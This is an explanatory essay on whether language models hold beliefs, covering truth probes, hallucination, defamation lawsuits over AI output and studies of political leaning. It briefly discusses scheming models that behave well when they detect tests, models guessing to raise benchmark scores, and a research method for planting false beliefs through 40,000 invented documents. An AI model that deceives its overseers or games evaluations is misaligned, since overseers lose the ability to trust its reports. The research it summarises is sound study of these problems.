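- *Accuracy.* What the probe reads should mostly be right where the model ought to know the answer. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. In the same way, a test should include "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Humans have free will".
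- *Coherence.* "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them.
- *Uniformity.* The same method should work for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If it now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state.

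Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Uniformity matters because a truth probe is mainly meant to detect what a model represents as true on questions outside the probe's training set. Marks and Tegmark's work provides weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this criterion as partly practical. A model that stored truths about cities and about numbers in unrelated ways might still track the truth, but researchers could not use a probe trained on cities to find what the model represents as true about numbers.

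Use is the hardest criterion to test. If researchers change the model's record of "people" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. They have no such simple prediction for truth, because an honest model and a deceptive one write different things even though both do better with accurate beliefs. Testing for use therefore requires some idea of what the model is trying to do, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on that inconclusive.

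### Facts planted by training

Researchers can also study belief by trying to create it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how deeply the model held them. They compared a persuasive prompt, direct edits to parts of the network, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false facts ranged from the plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

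One of the planted facts was the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and invented documents both led models to apply the planted facts widely in tasks like these, but direct edits mostly didn't. The documents included news articles and textbook passages, so a model that applied the planted temperature to oven software was doing more than repeating their wording.

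Of the two successful methods, document training made planted facts more resistant to challenge. When a second AI model argued against the planted fact for four turns, prompted models often abandoned it, while document-trained models usually kept it and argued back. Document-trained models also mostly kept it after the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Absurd facts held up less well. One model used the wrong law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. If belief is all or nothing, it is hard to say what that model believed.

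For all but the most absurd claims, standard truth probes generally classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim came from a prompt or from documents. A probe can therefore give the same result for a claim that the model will defend and one that it will soon drop.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they hadn't planted, and looked for a single direction that separated truths from falsehoods across all 60 subjects. They trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods. But with document training, it missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, which were among the most plausible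 falsehoods.

Including planted truths was sensible because the probe could otherwise have succeeded by detecting anything learned from artificial documents. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. Their probe drew partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something sounds, and the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. A model might represent a claim as both surprising and true.

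*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two methods by training models to accept whatever facts appear in a special section of the prompt. This works better than ordinary prompting, but a model trained this way still drops the resulting beliefs when someone argues with it over several turns.

### Checking a denial of sentience

Truth probes offer a way to check what a chatbot says about itself. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) examine whether models that deny being sentient represent that denial internally as true. Their study, first released in January 2026, covers openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. They asked the models roughly 50 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and repeated each one about humans and about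 language models in general. They also asked negated versions and more specific questions about emotions and the senses.

Truth classifiers trained on easy questions have an obvious flaw. The model nearly always gives the right answer, so a classifier might learn to predict the word "Yes" instead of what the model takes to be true. Kaiser and Enderby made the two come apart by sometimes instructing the model to answer "Yes" to everything, or "No" to everything. They also included questions about knowledge that models are under pressure to deny having, such as how to assemble a firearm. For Qwen3-32B, the average probabilities of "Yes" on the general questions were:

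| Does the question concern ... | Model's own answer | Truth classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Humans? | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Language models in general? | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The model itself? | 0.12 | 0.07 |

These readings come from logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the model's internal activity into a probability. Retraining this classifier on different material, such as questions about animals and the locations of cities, gave almost the same reading for the model itself, 0.06.

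The study also tested two methods designed to isolate truth, Marks and Tegmark's difference between averages and the two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues. Both carried over less well than logistic regression, which is simpler. When the instructions said to answer "Yes" to everything, the averaging probe's reading for the model's own sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, largely following the output. The two-direction probe was also unsteady, while logistic regression stayed below 0.25. On new questions about fraud and cybersecurity, the model denied having knowledge that it probably had, and only logistic regression indicated that the denials might be untruthful.

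That success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier was trained on very similar cases. They included questions about drugs and violent crime that were labeled "yes" even if the model said no. The classifier may have learned to label questions about forbidden knowledge "yes", which would also cover the new subject of fraud. No comparable training set exists for sentience, because nobody can supply a confirmed case of a model falsely denying that it is sentient.

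Kaiser and Enderby find no clear evidence that the denials are lies. They point out that a model can be truthful and still lack accurate knowledge of itself, as people often do. If training on invented documents can make a probe classify a planted falsehood as true, training a model to deny sentience might make a probe classify that denial as true, whether or not it is correct.

In a 2025 study, Berg and colleagues weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model, and the model claimed to be conscious more often. This could mean that the model had been lying and stopped. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the edit may instead have changed what the model believed, and they propose running truth classifiers during such edits. That would help only if the classifiers stay reliable while researchers alter the activity they measure.

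When asked about their senses, some text-only models gave fairly high probabilities to having hearing, touch, smell or taste. Their written reasoning indicates that they often took "you" to mean the user. A truth probe can at best detect what a model judges true under its own interpretation of the question.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that this line of research starts in the wrong place, because internal evidence can't identify a belief until studies of behaviour have established what to look for. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as settled when deciding how to act, even if they don't believe it. An electrician who thinks a wire is probably dead may still treat it as live until she has tested it.

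Acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to some degree, since it can occur in any subject, has to be fairly consistent and guides action. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief stays much the same across contexts unless the evidence changes. A probe that has only learned to separate true statements from false ones does not measure this difference.

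Friedman and Duede draw a parallel from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark through an electric field, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching fish hunt that such signals are mainly communication and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

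Friedman and Duede recommend observing language models' behaviour across many kinds of conversation. They cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This is useful to know before relying on a model in a long conversation, but it doesn't show whether the models changed what they believed or only what they accepted.

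The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that behaviour is least informative in the cases where people most want to know what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable scheming model would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest one by its behaviour. If such a model can recognise a test, adding more tests may only produce more good behaviour, but something inside the model might still reveal the deception.

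However, the same paper shows why the reply still has to rely on behaviour. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies, which requires knowing what the model believed at the time. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt meant to make a model lie may change its beliefs instead, in which case its false statement is honest.

Friedman and Duede are therefore right that probes need support from behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behaviour should always override them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, debate showed that models held some prompted claims only shallowly, although the standard probe had classified those claims as true. The stricter probe, however, picked out some planted facts that models had defended in debate. Researchers could establish what a probe measures in situations where a model has no reason to hide anything, then use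 it where behaviour may mislead. This assumes that the model represents truth in the same way in both situations, which is a strong assumption and hard to check.

Researchers can also use probes in the varied contexts that Friedman and Duede want. They could raise the stakes of a decision without adding evidence, then add evidence while keeping the stakes the same. A probe whose reading changed only with the evidence would be tracking something more like belief, and one whose reading changed only with the stakes would be tracking something more like acceptance. Kaiser and Enderby's instruction to answer "Yes" to everything is a crude step in this direction, because it changes the model's task without adding evidence. The logistic regression probe's reading stayed fairly steady, but its training had included the same instruction. A convincing test would change the stakes in ways that were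 absent from the probe's training.

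## What follows for judging what a model knows

Anyone can check how often a model's answers are right without first settling whether it believes them. Something that knows nothing can still be very reliable. A thermometer has no beliefs about the weather, but it can accurately show that it is 12 degrees outside. People who say that a model only generates text often skip the check. They infer that the model knows nothing, and wrongly conclude from this that nobody can rely on it.

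### Knowledge, reliability and learning from an answer

The inference runs together three questions: whether the model knows the answer, whether it is reliable about such things, and whether a reader can gain knowledge from it. Some simpler sources of information show how the answers can differ:

| Source | Does it know? | Is it reliable? | Can people learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working thermometer | No | Yes | Yes |
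| A thermometer that sticks on half of all days | No | No | Only if something shows which days |
| A doctor who knows the diagnosis but lies about it | Yes | No | No |
| A teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately | No | Yes | Probably |

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution, and so doesn't know that it happened, but teaches it anyway. Lackey argues that the pupils can still learn about evolution in class. If so, a speaker can pass on knowledge without having it. Other philosophers could reply that the pupils are learning from the biologists whose work the teacher repeats. The pupils end up knowing about evolution on both accounts, so a chatbot's lack of belief wouldn't by itself prevent its users from gaining knowledge through it.

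In *Large Language Epistemology*, the blogger humbleknowledge compares language models with textbooks. A textbook doesn't know anything either, but people trust it because they trust its authors. A model combines material from a vast number of writers, so no particular set of authors can vouch for its output. People therefore have to base their trust in a model mainly on its track record, as they do with a thermometer.

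Unlike a thermometer, which measures only one thing, a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and a good record in one field may not carry over to another. Suppose a chatbot is right about 98% of capital cities and 20% of the birthdays of little-known people, and sounds equally sure of both. If asked equal numbers of each, it will be right 59% of the time, which is a badly misleading estimate of its accuracy on either. Someone who believes one of its correct birthdays has a true belief only by luck, which isn't knowledge on the usual philosophical definition.

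humbleknowledge compares a language model to someone who has spent their whole life on a spaceship, reading about the Earth's forests in its library. This person would be right about most things the library covers but would make odd mistakes beyond it. The post concludes that models are best at facts that hold regardless of context and will probably never be reliable about matters that depend on local circumstances. The first claim is plausible, although the post doesn't test it. The claim about local circumstances seems too strong, since a user can describe them in the prompt.

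### Knowing the rules and breaking them

Some critics accept that models have knowledge but deny that they use it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, says chatbots have knowledge in the loose sense that a book does, because their answers are often right. He asks whether this knowledge guides what they do. Knowledge necessarily guided the "knowledge-based systems" of earlier AI research, because these programs used their stored facts to select actions, and different facts would have led to different actions.

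Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a game. In another small experiment, a chatbot agreed that it should comply with users' requests, but when he asked it to stop responding, it responded. Broersen admits that this test may seem unfair, because the software makes the chatbot answer every message.

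Broersen argues that more training can't fix the problem. His thought experiment involves chess books that state the rules wrongly but record games in which every move is legal. A model trained on them would recite the wrong rules but play legal moves, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. Broersen concludes that token prediction has no mechanism for connecting a model's statements with its behavior. The two usually agree in ordinary models because the people who wrote the training text mostly did what they said. He expects the gap to be widest in ethics, and thinks human ratings widen it further because raters shape the model's conduct while its statements about ethics still come from books.

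Broersen didn't train such a model. If he had, and it had behaved as he predicts, this would have shown only that contradictory texts can produce a disconnected model. Ordinary texts might still produce a connected one. In ordinary texts a connection would help prediction, because the rule that bishops move diagonally still holds in positions that no recorded game has reached.

Researchers can test whether models connect what they state with what they do by changing what a model has learned and observing its behaviour. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with planted facts came close to this, with mixed results. Their model used a false baking temperature in oven software, which is hard to reconcile with Broersen's claim that a chatbot's stated knowledge is "never the basis" for its behaviour. But the model that both used and rejected a false law of gravity shows the kind of disconnect he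 describes.

Broersen also concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt can guide a chatbot's behaviour. This matters more now that many models write notes before they answer, because a model can write down a rule and then apply it. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

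Broersen acknowledges that people also fail to act on what they know. But he argues that a person shown a contradiction between their words and their conduct will explain it or change one of them, whereas a chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to, and then often repeats the mistake. That was a fair description of many chatbots, but it fits less well when an assistant runs its own code and corrects an error after a test fails.

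His argument supports treating a model's correct description of how to do something as weak evidence that the model can do it, though it doesn't establish a permanent limit. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot plays legal chess should watch it play.

### When the likely answer is false

Broersen regards hallucinations as another symptom of the disconnect. A simpler explanation for many of them is that the training text contained the wrong answer or no answer.

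TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The larger models of the time generally gave more false answers than the smaller ones. This was surprising, because larger models did better on most other tests, but it makes sense if the models were imitating people.

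Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise the question repeat the misconception and 30% correct it. A base model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives the truth 0.95 and the misconception 0.05 has a loss of 2.11:

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \qquad -(0.7\ln 0.05 + 0.3\ln 0.95) \approx 2.11$$

Training on these texts would therefore push the more truthful model towards the misconception. A larger model can match the texts more closely, including their mistakes.

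The result describes base models from 2021, not current assistants. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories. It has a good chance of working because the training text usually also contains the right answer to a well-known misconception, and the model only has to learn to give that answer instead.

Some theories of hallucination measure a model against its training text instead of the world. According to *Innovation* (2026), an influential framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed in 2024 has no separate notion of truth. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. The framework would therefore count a correct new theorem as a hallucination, but wouldn't count an error copied from Wikipedia as one. This definition is convenient for proofs, but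 a user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs a different one.

### Facts that the training text rarely mentions

A model can also make an error when none of its sources contain one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from anything else it has learned. To show why this leads to false statements, the paper compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine giving a model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false, and counting a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that:

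$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the mixture that it misjudges. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated.

If a model must name a birthday for someone whose birthday was not in its training data, it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, ignoring leap years. No date stands out, so the model accepts none of them. This is right for the false half of the mixture and wrong for the true half, so the judging error is 0.5. With one true date, 364 false ones and a $\delta$ of 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Guessing a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also about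 99.7%.

To estimate how often such cases arise, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. This is because a collection with many facts seen only once has probably missed many others altogether. The model may still answer correctly about the facts that appear once, since it may have memorised them. The estimate assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so it doesn't apply directly to questions that a model can reason about.

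The proof applies to any system trained to match the distribution of a body of text, even one that composed whole documents at once. This undermines the popular explanation that models hallucinate because they produce one word after another. The paper remarks that people also speak one word at a time.

It also does not follow that every language model must hallucinate. A program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would be very limited but would never make anything up. It is harder to get a model to say "I don't know" when it should while still giving the answers it does have.

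### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that developers make this problem worse by the way they mark models' answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. If a model is right with probability $p$, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the average score for answering is:

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

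Since "I don't know" scores 0, the model should answer only if this number is positive. The results for three levels of confidence are:

| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

At 60% confidence, a guess earns 0.6 points on average under ordinary marking but loses 0.6 on average if the penalty for an error is 3 points. For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

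Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave it partial credit but might still score it below an answer containing mistakes. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers, as some school examinations have done. They argue that separate hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on most other tests than one that admits uncertainty.

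The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the tests cause. A public test affects a model only as far as developers train for it or use its scores to choose between versions. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know how much these scores matter, but the paper doesn't measure it. Connecting a model to a search engine helps but doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still raise the model's score when the search finds nothing.

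### Signs that a model doesn't know

Penalties for errors can only work if a model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong, and there is good evidence that models do. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that a model's own assessment of an answer helped to predict whether the answer was right.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and that the version trained with reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

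The two kinds of training explain much of this. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.9 to answers that turn out to be right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.98, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67. Training on prediction therefore pushes a model towards calibration. Rewarding right answers can push it away from calibration. If option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, a model that chooses them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always chooses A gets 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the evidence for A is no stronger.

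So the output probabilities can become overconfident while the model still has information about its uncertainty. Developers can try to recover that information in other ways, such as asking the model to state its confidence. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer assistants have been trained differently, so its chart doesn't show how well they are calibrated.

Calibration doesn't prevent hallucination either. A base model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but if it has to name a date, it will nearly always name a wrong one. The uncertainty is visible in the probabilities, but the reader sees only the date.

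In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found part of a mechanism that determines whether the model answers a question about a person or says it can't. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. The model could therefore name Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model made up an answer about the invented person.

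The mechanism responds to a familiar name, even if the model doesn't know the fact in question. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he hadn't written. This suggests people should be especially careful with obscure questions about famous people, because the name may be enough to make the model answer when it would otherwise decline. The study covers a single model that Anthropic has since replaced, so other models may handle unfamiliar names differently.

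Readers often can't detect this uncertainty from the text. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, readers became better at judging which answers were right. A model can thus contain useful information about its own reliability that its users never receive.

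### "Predicting what words will come next" in court

If a model's output were only text, a company might argue that the output makes no claims about anybody and so can't defame them. The court in the best-known American case didn't base its decision on that argument. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT summarised it correctly when he pasted in parts of the complaint. In a new conversation he gave it only a web address, and it replied that it couldn't access the internet. He kept entering the address, and it eventually described an invented lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

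Riehl was a friend of Walters and sat on the foundation's board. He soon confirmed that the accusation was false, and he didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025.

OpenAI told the court that its model generates text "by predicting what words will come next", but only as background. Its defence was that Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and had the real complaint, that nobody at the company knew of the false statement, and that Walters had suffered no harm. It also argued that the outcome would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog.

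The court agreed that Walters had failed to show a defamatory statement, fault or damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's finding that a user with Riehl's experience wouldn't have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. The court also refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a model it knew could make mistakes. The ruling therefore depended heavily on what this reader knew and on how little harm resulted. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight, since people increasingly trust AI and use it for professional decisions.

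Later cases have been harder for the companies. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a Delaware claim by an activist who says Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. The judge distinguished the Walters case, which the Georgia court had decided after both sides gathered evidence. The judge did not find Google liable, and Google accepted for this motion that AI output can be defamatory.

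Part of Starbuck's case against Google is that its AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that he couldn't call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams allowed the allegation because at this stage a claim only has to be possible. The figure is very weak evidence unless somebody can check it against Google's records, since a model can invent a statistic about itself as easily as any other detail.

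A Munich court went further in 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court treated the summaries as "independent, new, and substantive statements" by Google and rejected the argument that users know they should verify them. According to Security Management, the court also held that the statements had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. Google has said it will appeal.

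A pending American case may test what happens when readers do believe a false answer. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview included the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

### What to check instead of the label

"It only generates text" is equally true of good and bad answers, so a user needs other evidence to tell them apart. A good start is to consider how often people have written about the fact. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of texts, while a local official's may appear in one obituary. An answer about the official's birthday needs a source even if it sounds just as certain.

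It also matters whether the model had access to what it describes. ChatGPT summarised the gun-rights complaint correctly when Riehl pasted in the text, but invented one when it had only a link it couldn't open, so supplying a document is usually safer than naming it. If the model gives sources, the user should open them, because in the Munich case the cited pages didn't support the summary.

Repeating the question in several new conversations, as in Shanahan and colleagues' test, can expose a guess. If a model picked dates evenly at random, three attempts would agree only about once in 133,000 times, so agreement is good evidence that the model isn't purely guessing, though it may have learned a mistake. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a worse test, since a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" is easy but doesn't always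 work. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays even when told to answer only if it knew.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. By the same arithmetic as in the marking scheme, if a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, acting on it is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A dinner suggestion rarely needs that much certainty, but the dose of a medicine needs more. The user can quickly check the dose in the leaflet that comes with the medicine.

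## Whether answers to political questions show a leaning

You can't look up whether the rich pay too much tax as you can the dose of a medicine, so nobody can mark a language model's answer right or wrong. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers to many such questions lean to one side, and they have mostly found that they lean left. What this shows about a model depends on why its answers lean that way.

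### Three readings of a slanted answer

Suppose a model says that the government should do more for the poor. This may be an echo of the training text, if that text argues for the view more often than against it. Post-training may have instilled the stance, perhaps because the people who rated the answers liked it. Or the answer may belong to a character that the prompt called up, in which case another prompt could have called up a character who disagreed. Each reading predicts something different when researchers change the test:

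| Change to the test | Echo of the training text | Stance from post-training | Character called up by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The answer may shift, since people with different views use different words | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts if the wording suggests a different speaker |
| Translate it | The answer moves towards the views of people who write in that language | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts if the language suggests a different speaker |
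| Put it to the base model | The leaning is already there | The leaning is absent or different | There is no settled leaning |
| Ask for another persona | The answer follows what such people write | The usual leaning shows through | The answer follows the persona |

The readings can also be true together, because post-training might select a character who was already common in the training text, as the persona theory of Marks and colleagues suggests. The tests can therefore show what each source contributes, but they may not show that only one reading is correct.

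### What human feedback changed

An early comparison of base models with later ones came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options with the shares of Americans who had chosen them, both overall and in 60 groups. The score for a question with $N$ ordered options is:

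$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one set of answers into the other. Suppose there are four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the top two. If a model puts all its probability on "a great deal", half of that probability must move one step to match the group, so the model scores 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model that puts all its probability on "not at all" scores about 0.17.

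The average scores for one of OpenAI's base models, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which had human-feedback training, were:

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and about equally far from liberals and conservatives, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. This fits the idea that post-training instilled a stance. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, so its answers did not reflect the disagreement among real liberals.

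Feedback doesn't always move a model to the left, since AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models. OpenAI's models best matched groups that resembled the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues couldn't confirm that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its commercial models.

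### What the training text contains

When developers publish their training data, researchers can check it directly for a leaning that the model may be repeating. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify the documents. About 5% of the documents used to train the base models were politically engaged, and among these there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. OLMo's post-training data contained less political material but leaned further left, with ratios of about 6.3 to 1 in the example dialogues and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

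Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' own stances. They took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare, and wrote each one in 72 versions. They sampled 30 answers to each version, which made 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the results into eight issues and compared them with the stance of the training documents:

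$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

$S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ is the number that oppose it, so 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents give a stance of 0.5. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between documents and models was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was about 0.92 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after training on example dialogues. The base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions.

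This supports the echo reading and is consistent with the earlier finding about davinci. A base model that leans slightly left and spreads its probability over several options will give answers that resemble those of a divided public, so it can be closest to moderates on the score that Santurkar and colleagues used. Ceron and colleagues also found weak and inconsistent signals from base models.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. It rests on eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say that it doesn't establish cause. The data sets also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 among those used for base models, so a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Pythia's answers slightly favored restrictive migration policy, even though its training text was on balance against such a policy and had the strongest leftward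 skew of the base-model data. This is only a weak counterexample, because many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

Training on example dialogues blurs the difference between an echo and an instilled stance. The model still learns by predicting text at this stage, so any stance it picks up echoes a smaller and more lopsided collection of text. A developer who collects helpful dialogues without checking their politics could strengthen a leaning by accident.

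### Rewording, translating and declining to choose

Many studies of political leaning have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and places people on an economic scale and a social one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

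Without that pressure, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one for 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the responses that didn't pick an option. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then increased the pressure, eventually telling the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompt included threats.

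If a model takes a side on a political question only when instructed to, its choice may be worth knowing, but it is poor evidence of what the model tells ordinary users, who rarely ask it to fill in a questionnaire.

Small changes in wording also affected the forced answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked a Mistral model how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0, where negative numbers are on the left. For both models in this experiment, the largest gap between two wordings was wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

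When the researchers asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. If the models had been expressing different political characters, some switches in both directions would have been likely. The one-way pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with whatever statement a multiple-choice question presents.

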